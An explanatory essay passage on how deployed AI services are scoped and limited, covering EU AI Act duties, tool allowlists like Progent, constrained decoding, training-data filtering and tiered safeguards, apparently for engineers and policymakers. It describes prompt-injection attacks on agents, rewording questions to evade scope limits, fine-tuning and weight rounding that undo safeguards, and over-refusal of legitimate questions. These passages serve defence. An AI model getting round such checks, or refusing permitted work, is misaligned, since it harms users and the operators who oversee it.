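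Logs also don't show reliably whether the model did the job. Anthropic publishes a success rate, but Claude judges which tasks succeeded. By that measure, people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when the researchers compared people doing the same narrow tasks. Longtime users may have learned to get more out of the same models, which would mean customers can get more from a service with practice. Anthropic acknowledges that people who got poor results may instead have stopped using Claude.

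### Health questions in the documents and in the logs

People ask models for medical advice even though developers discourage it. Liang and colleagues found that developers of medical models often warn that a model "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool". OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited tailored advice that requires a license, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional was involved. In January 2026, OpenAI opened a separate section of ChatGPT for health questions, where people can connect their medical records, and stated that the section was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. This exclusion was narrower than the one for CLIP, for which OpenAI had put any deployed use out of scope.

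The ChatGPT study put 5.7% of messages under health, fitness, beauty or self-care, and 1.9% under relationships and personal reflection. Even the smaller share is nearly 50 million messages a day, out of about 2.5 billion. The health category covers skin care as well as chest pain, so its share doesn't measure how many people wanted medical advice.

In the June edition of its index, Anthropic reports that conversations shift towards emotional support and medical questions at weekends, and that requests for sleep advice peak at about five in the morning. These figures are shares of conversations, which can rise because other uses fall, so they don't establish that people turn to Claude when they can't reach a doctor. Suppose that 35 of every 100 weekday conversations are personal, including 4 that are medical. If the other 65 drop to 36 on Saturday and the personal ones stay the same, the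 personal share rises from 35% to 49%, close to the rise Anthropic observed. The medical share rises from 4% to 5.6%, although the number of medical questions is the same.

The documents and the logs need not contradict each other, because a policy against diagnosis still allows general information about illness. But people move from asking for general information to asking about their own case within a conversation. Somebody asks what causes chest pain after meals, gets a sensible answer, and then adds that she is 54, has had the pain since this morning and wants to know whether to go to the hospital. Both messages would probably get the same topic label. The logs can show that many people ask such questions, which the documents do not, but neither shows how often the answers are right, which takes a test in which doctors grade them.

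### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a system's intended purpose helps determine who has which duties. The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Because sales material counts, a provider that advertises a use on its website can't exclude that use by disclaiming it in a model card. If the intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants or judging creditworthiness, the system is usually high-risk and its provider has many more duties.

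This approach doesn't fit a model with no particular purpose, so the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Providers must document the model's intended tasks and acceptable use policy, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Developers who release a model under a free and open license are exempt from these duties unless the model poses systemic risk. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) had already tried to combine model cards with an earlier draft of the Act, so that one set of documents could serve both engineers and inspectors.

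Suppose the refund shop advertises a warehouse job and gets 60 applications. The manager pastes them into a paid general chat assistant, which its seller markets for writing and research, and asks for a ranking. Ranking applicants is on the list of sensitive uses. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes the purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The shop would then need a risk management process, technical documentation, records, human oversight and a formal assessment before using the system. Lawmakers have postponed these duties, which did not yet apply in October 2026.

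The seller would no longer count as the provider of that system, though it would have to give the shop information and technical access unless it had clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If the seller had instead advertised the assistant for screening applicants, it would have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start, and the shop would have had only the lighter duties of a user.

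The Act does not say what counts as modifying a purpose. The manager changed no software and may do this only once. If pasting in the applications is enough, many small employers will become providers without knowing it. If it isn't, the high-risk duties may fall on neither the shop nor a seller that never mentioned hiring, although the 60 applicants face the same risk.

In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of that, so a company can bring out an ability the original developer never documented and still be far below the threshold.

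### Whom an out-of-scope list protects

Skeptics argue that out-of-scope lists exist mainly to shift liability from the developer to whoever uses the model. The exemption in Article 25 supports this view, since it lets a developer avoid a duty by adding one sentence. So does the common statement in model cards that third parties who deploy the model are responsible for reducing its risks. Disclaimers of this kind were also far more common among the 100 most downloaded models, whose developers have the most to lose from a lawsuit. However, that comparison rests on fewer than 40 cards, and popular models tend to come from organizations that document everything more fully.

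Defenders of the lists say the lists help buyers choose. *Building Trust* (2024) proposes adding a field called Scope to model cards, where a producer would name known problems it can't or won't fix. The sample entry warns that a language model has no protections and that prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in its input, are out of scope. This entry can limit the producer's liability and let it turn away complaints about prompt injection, and buyers who read it know to add a filter or pick another model.

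A little evidence suggests that buyers pay attention to model cards. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none. For one batch of 16, weekly downloads rose by 29% while a comparison group barely changed. For the other 26, downloads rose by about 2%, the same as in the comparison group, possibly because the period included Thanksgiving. The 29% rise doesn't show that anyone read the warnings, because a longer card may just make a model look well maintained.

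An entry's usefulness depends on whether the buyer can check it. A shop can tell whether its messages are shorter than 100 tokens or in a language other than English, and can choose a different model if they are. It can't act on a warning against inadequate risk assessment, which only shifts blame to the shop. European law gives developers a reason to write that second kind of entry, but also limits how much it protects them. The provider of a high-risk system must plan for misuse that results from reasonably foreseeable human behavior, even if its own instructions forbid that misuse. A company that publishes how often its customers do something will find it hard to argue later that it could not have foreseen that behavior.

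## Limiting what a service built on a general model can do

An operator who wants to prevent a use has to build a limit into the service, because calling the use out of scope doesn't prevent it. The limit can be in the model's weights, its interface or its access rules. Developers can train the model so that it lacks an ability or declines to show it. Operators can restrict the tools, inputs and output formats that connect the model to everything else. Whoever runs the model can also let some customers do more with the same model than others.

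### Drexler's case for limits at the boundary

Drexler thought that engineers could control a system at its boundaries without understanding the network inside. His argument about missing information also applies to chains of components, because a component can't pass on information it never received, however it encodes its messages. He added that digital systems store memory separately, so an operator can let a system finish a task without letting it retain anything from the task.

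If the shop's order tool returns the items, dates and prices but leaves out the card number, and nothing else supplies it, no message from a customer can make the assistant reveal it. The operator doesn't need to try hundreds of prompts to be sure.

The argument does not help with what the model learned in pretraining, such as what receipts look like, so for that knowledge the shop can only limit the model's output.

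### Counting the assistant's possible actions

Suppose the shop rebuilds the refund assistant with the same order and payment tools, but ordinary software around the model now enforces stricter limits. Customers log in and can reach only their own orders, each order gets at most one refund of up to 100 euros, and the money goes back to the card that paid. The assistant can give only three replies: approve, refuse or pass to a clerk.

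A customer with three orders can trigger three lookups. Each order can be refunded in any of 10,000 amounts, from 0.01 to 100.00 euros, which gives 30,000 possible refunds. With the three replies, that makes 30,006 possible actions, and the customer can never get more than 300 euros. The operator can guarantee this limit without testing the model, because even a model that always made the worst choice would stay within it.

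The guarantee depends on exactly what the software limits. If it capped each payment but allowed any number of payments per order, the list would still have 30,006 entries, but fifty payments on one order would cost the shop 5,000 euros. A limit per customer may also be too loose for the shop as a whole. If 10,000 customers each have one order, the worst case is a million euros. The shop could send every case to a clerk once the day's refunds reach 2,000 euros, though honest customers would then wait longer on busy days.

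The fixed replies also limit how much a customer can learn from the assistant. Each reply is one of three, so it carries at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of information, and a customer would need at least 631 replies to learn the contents of a receipt containing 1,000 bits.

Customers dislike a bare refusal, so the shop might write 20 standard reasons for each decision and let the assistant choose among the 60 combinations. Staff could read all of them before launch. If the assistant can instead add an explanation of up to 200 tokens in its own words, there are about $50{,}000^{200} \approx 10^{940}$ possible replies, including fake receipts, and staff cannot read them all.

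A tool that runs code further expands what the service can do, because it accepts any program even though it is a single entry on the list of tools. Rice's theorem means that no checker can vet every program in advance, so the operator would have to limit the environment the code runs in, for example by cutting off the network and stopping every program after ten seconds.

| Version of the assistant | Possible actions | What the operator can still guarantee |
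|---|---|---|
| Two tools, 3 fixed replies | 30,006 | At most 300 euros for this customer, and no other text |
| Two tools, 60 prewritten replies | 30,063 | The same limit, and staff have read every reply |
| Two tools, free text | About $10^{940}$ | The same limit, but almost any text |
| Two tools, free text and a tool that runs code | Any program that fits, as well as almost any text | The same limit, if the code can't reach the payment system |

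### Checking every tool call

Security engineers call a list of permitted actions an allowlist. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system that enforces such lists on AI agents. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, which are the values the model passes to it. The system blocks any call that matches no rule. If a customer's orders have the numbers 5511, 5512 and 5513, the shop's two rules would work like this:

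| Call that the model makes | Result |
|---|---|
| Look up order 5512 | Allowed |
| Refund 80 euros for order 5512 | Allowed |
| Refund 180 euros for order 5512 | Blocked, because the amount is over the cap |
| Refund 80 euros for order 7040 | Blocked, because the order belongs to someone else |
| Send an email | Blocked, because no rule mentions email |

The software only compares names and numbers, so a persuasive customer can't change the result.

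Most agents are harder to restrict because the permissions they need depend on the task. In Progent's main example, a user asks an assistant to do a list of jobs that a colleague has emailed. Nobody knows which tools the jobs require until the assistant reads the list, and another email contains a hostile instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Progent uses a language model to write the first rules from the user's request and to propose changes as the work goes on. A separate logic solver then checks whether each change adds permissions. Changes that only remove permissions take effect immediately, while additions need approval.

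On AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an assistant, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% without a defense to 1.0%. On a second test, ASB, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. An older defense, which removed whole tools without checking the arguments passed to them, blocked more useful work and stopped fewer attacks.

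These results barely test Progent's formal guarantee that permissions never grow without approval, because Shi and colleagues approved every addition automatically to simulate a careless user. The protection therefore depended on the language model not proposing a dangerous permission. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every addition, attacks on AgentDojo never succeeded. This review took little work because only 6% of the changes were additions.

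*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent checks only tool calls, so it doesn't prevent attacks on the agent's text. Its guarantees also depend on correct and complete rules, and people often make mistakes when they write rules by hand. If a programmer at the shop types 1000 instead of 100 for the cap, the software will enforce a cap of 1000.

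The refund assistant's task never changes, so a programmer can write the rules once and no language model needs to update them. But the rules would still allow an 80-euro refund for a vase that the customer dropped, because they only limit the size of the assistant's mistakes.

### Letting through only valid tokens

The shop can enforce the fixed replies through constrained decoding, which applies to outputs much the same idea that language-theoretic security applies to inputs. Before the model adds a token, a program called a parser reads the reply so far and works out which tokens could come next in a valid reply. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add to 1. For example, if the valid replies are "approve", "refuse" and "pass to clerk", and each word is one token, the first token can only be "approve", "refuse" or "pass".

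| Reply so far | The model's probabilities | After the software removes invalid tokens |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Sorry 0.50, refuse 0.30, approve 0.15, pass 0.05 | refuse 0.60, approve 0.30, pass 0.10 |
| pass | to 0.70, along 0.30 | to 1 |
| pass to | manager 0.60, clerk 0.40 | clerk 1 |
| pass to clerk | please 0.80, end of reply 0.20 | end of reply 1 |

Without the software's restriction, the model would most likely have begun an apology. It still assigns "Sorry" a probability of one half, but the software always blocks the word.

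*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) showed that the rules for a valid reply can also depend on the input. For each conversation, the shop could write a grammar that contains only that customer's order numbers, so that the assistant could not name anyone else's.

### What a fixed form costs

Researchers disagree about how much a fixed format lowers the quality of answers. *The Format Tax* (2026) compared six models on three tasks and four formats. Average accuracy was 61.5% when the models answered freely and 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format. Enforcing the format as well lowered accuracy to 55.7% but raised the share of answers in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%. On these figures, most of the loss in accuracy comes from asking for the format.

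*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite. Asking three models for JSON, a common data format, changed their accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing the format then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points with Llama-3.1-8B. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) proves that enforcement does no harm if the prompt and the expected output format stay the same. It also reports gains of up to 17.4%, and the most consistent gains came from ruling out answers that the task makes invalid.

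The condition in the proof may explain part of the disagreement. A model that tends to write answers in one format could lose accuracy when the grammar requires another. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) warns that a model might write "890000" if the software blocks a comma it was about to put in a number. An assistant that was about to write "8,50" euros might write "850" instead, though the shop's cap would at least catch that error.

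Small models seem most at risk of filling in a required form correctly but with the wrong answer. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that producing the form can be a substantial part of the work for a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and that a rigid form leaves no room for intermediate steps. Developers can add a field for reasoning before the field for the answer, as the tests in *JSONSchemaBench* do. They can also train the model on the grammar, which raised the quality of constrained output by 9.8 points on average in *GrammarRL* (2026).

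After it adds the form, the shop should therefore measure again how often the assistant agrees with the clerk, using the model it plans to run. Counting malformed replies won't help, because there will be none even if wrong refusals have doubled.

### Asking a free-text assistant to stay on topic

Many services need free conversation, so their operators rely on an instruction such as "answer only questions about refunds". In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by using written instructions to turn each of 20 models with public weights into 21 different single-purpose assistants. On average, the models failed to refuse 12% of plainly off-topic questions, and 71% when the researchers reworded the questions to look on-topic.

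The overall score combines refusing off-topic questions with accepting legitimate ones. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model scored highest, at 80%, partly because it refused so many questions, though these included about 27% of the legitimate ones. Qwen-3, with 235 billion parameters, accepted 99% of legitimate questions and refused 99% of the plain off-topic ones, but only 29% of the disguised ones. Reminding the models of their instructions or of the question raised scores considerably, by 41% for one Llama model.

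Developers can also train a model to stay within its scope. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared several ways to do this. In one experiment, they wanted a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to accept six kinds of language task, such as summarizing, and refuse everything else. They used mathematics and programming as the examples of what to refuse, then also tested the model on other off-topic tasks.

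| Method | Permitted tasks refused | Mathematics and programming refused | New kinds of off-topic task refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning on answers and refusals | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Training on preferred answers | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit-breaking | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit-breaking | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| A separate classifier that reads the model's activations | 19% | 100% | 91% |

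Fine-tuning taught the model to refuse the subjects in its examples, but it refused fewer new kinds of request than a model given only an instruction. In other experiments, fine-tuning worked best when the examples of what to refuse were varied. The classifier caught the most new kinds of request but also rejected nearly a fifth of permitted requests. For most of the methods, the refusal rate for new kinds of request differed a good deal between tasks.

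Even with the best of them, 9% of unfamiliar off-topic requests to a shop's assistant get through. The shop could reasonably rely on this to keep the assistant from writing poems, which are harmless, but not to keep it from writing receipts.

Yunis and colleagues also found that fine-tuning mostly changed how the model processed the last part of a prompt, while circuit-breaking changed its processing throughout, which may be why circuit-breaking held up better against hostile prompts. Fine-tuning taught the model to reply "I cannot answer that", but nothing in the experiment suggests that it removed the model's ability to do mathematics.

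### Leaving knowledge out of the weights

A more thorough approach is to keep the model from learning a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, removing text related to biological threats from the training data for some of them. Their simplest filter discarded every document containing two or more terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. On one form of a test about such threats, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

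The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of related text, while a few hundred steps or fewer are usually enough to undo safeguards developers add after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles also quickly undid circuit-breaking, one of those later safeguards, but had no effect on the filtered models. A business that fine-tunes a model on its own letters could therefore remove a safeguard without meaning to.

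When given the summary of a scientific paper in the prompt, the filtered models could still answer questions about it well. This fits Drexler's argument, which required the information to be missing both in training and in use. Adding circuit-breaking made the models worse at using such summaries, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests the removal of single tokens from training data instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. The filtered models scored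 close to chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse in biology and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

Small fragments matter because a model can learn from very little. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a few words of it. Anyone relying on Drexler's argument about missing information would have to be sure that the information was completely missing, but a filter that sorts billions of documents will make mistakes.

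A classifier that filters hazardous documents out of training data will also discard useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a classifier built by O'Brien's group catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but that 56% of the documents it flags are harmless.

Shilov and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model without depending on perfect labels. During training, they let documents labeled as biology change only a small, designated part of the network, and afterwards they set that part to zero. In a simpler experiment, they tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. Spanish text that the labels missed still changed mostly the designated part. In the biology experiment, training needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

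### How durable removal is

Removal of an ability is durable if someone with the weights needs a lot of fine-tuning to restore it. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. After unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, fine-tuning on 13 million tokens of biology text restored the model to the level of one that had never lost the subject. Their own method took 92 million tokens to undo, and two versions of data filtering took 85 million and 92 million. Their method was therefore about as durable as filtering, and its advantage is that it keeps more of the model's other knowledge.

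All these figures depend on how hard the researchers tried to restore the capability. *DETER* (2026) cites work that used better-chosen fine-tuning settings and found much less durability than earlier papers had reported. Rathi and Radford searched for the learning rate that restored each model fastest, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used a single learning rate. The 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues reported may therefore overstate how durable filtering is, although filtering has held up better than unlearning in each of these comparisons.

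Even routine engineering can restore capabilities that unlearning suppressed. Companies often compress a model by rounding its weights, and *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) explains that rounding can erase the small changes that unlearning made. The paper's method leaves the weights unchanged and redirects the model's activations while it runs. On a test of hazardous hacking knowledge, the method lowered a model's accuracy from 43% to 26%, while its accuracy on general knowledge fell by less than a point. But anyone who runs the model without the redirection is running the original model.

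Filtering training data is already common in biology models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, including humans. Other researchers later improved some of the model's risky abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes, though nobody knows how strong those abilities would have been without the filter.

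Removing a subject from the training data works best when the subject stands apart from the rest of what people write about. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) asks whether removal can work for knowledge of how to attack computer networks, since defenders need much of the same knowledge, and whether dangerous abilities could emerge from data that passed the filter. Removal suits the shop's problem even less. A model that knows what a genuine receipt looks like can write a fake one, so no filter could take away the ability to fake receipts without also taking away that knowledge.

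### One model with different safeguards

Developers who keep their weights private can decide who uses which abilities. Anthropic offers one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. In its June 2026 system card for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

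OpenAI made a similar division within a single product, GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI says it plans to widen access and offer less restrictive safeguards.

Such safeguards often include classifiers, additional models that read either the main model's activations or the requests and replies themselves, and block requests and replies on forbidden subjects. With them, a developer can help a security company test its own software without offering the same help to everyone. But Rathi and Radford note that outsiders have found ways around them with few resources.

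Someone who tests Fable 5.1 and sees it refuse a hacking request learns about its safeguards but very little about its weights. Conversely, the operator of a service built on the model may not know that its safeguards have changed. Suppose the refund shop's fraud team asks its supplier for looser safeguards so that it can study forged documents, and the supplier changes the setting for the whole account. The refund assistant then has looser safeguards too, even though nobody at the shop changed the assistant itself.

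O'Brien and colleagues suggest another way to divide access. A developer could filter a sensitive subject out of the training data, put it in a separate database, and connect the database only for trusted users. Anyone who stole the weights would get much less than if classifiers were the only protection. The developer could also cut off a user's access by disconnecting the database. But this works only for knowledge that the model can pick up by reading. If a skill takes long practice in training, the model might not be able to learn it from documents.

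### When a setting changes

The limits on the shop's assistant hold only while software enforces them. If a programmer switches off the fixed replies to investigate a bug, the assistant can write an apology, a poem or a receipt in its next message, because these abilities were already in the model's weights. The cap on refunds would still hold, because a different part of the software enforces it.

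Drexler's argument about boundaries has held up better than his claim that off-task abilities would be absent, because an operator can bound what a service does to the outside world without knowing what the model can do. Drexler also expected boundaries to affect which abilities a system develops. He argued that if engineers trained a system with access to an efficient outside tool, it wouldn't develop the same ability internally, so people could see whenever it used that ability. But a general model has already learned arithmetic when a shop buys it, and connecting a calculator doesn't remove that ability.

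Drexler also suggested watching which resources a system tries to use. He wrote that a system that organizes food production has reason to contact delivery services, but a request from it for help making neurotoxins should set off a warning. The shop can similarly record blocked calls. If the assistant normally tries to exceed the refund cap twice a week and suddenly does so forty times in a day, customers may have found a new way to persuade it, or the supplier may have changed the model. The cap blocked those forty attempts, but the same persuasion may be working on refunds below 100 euros, which the software lets through.
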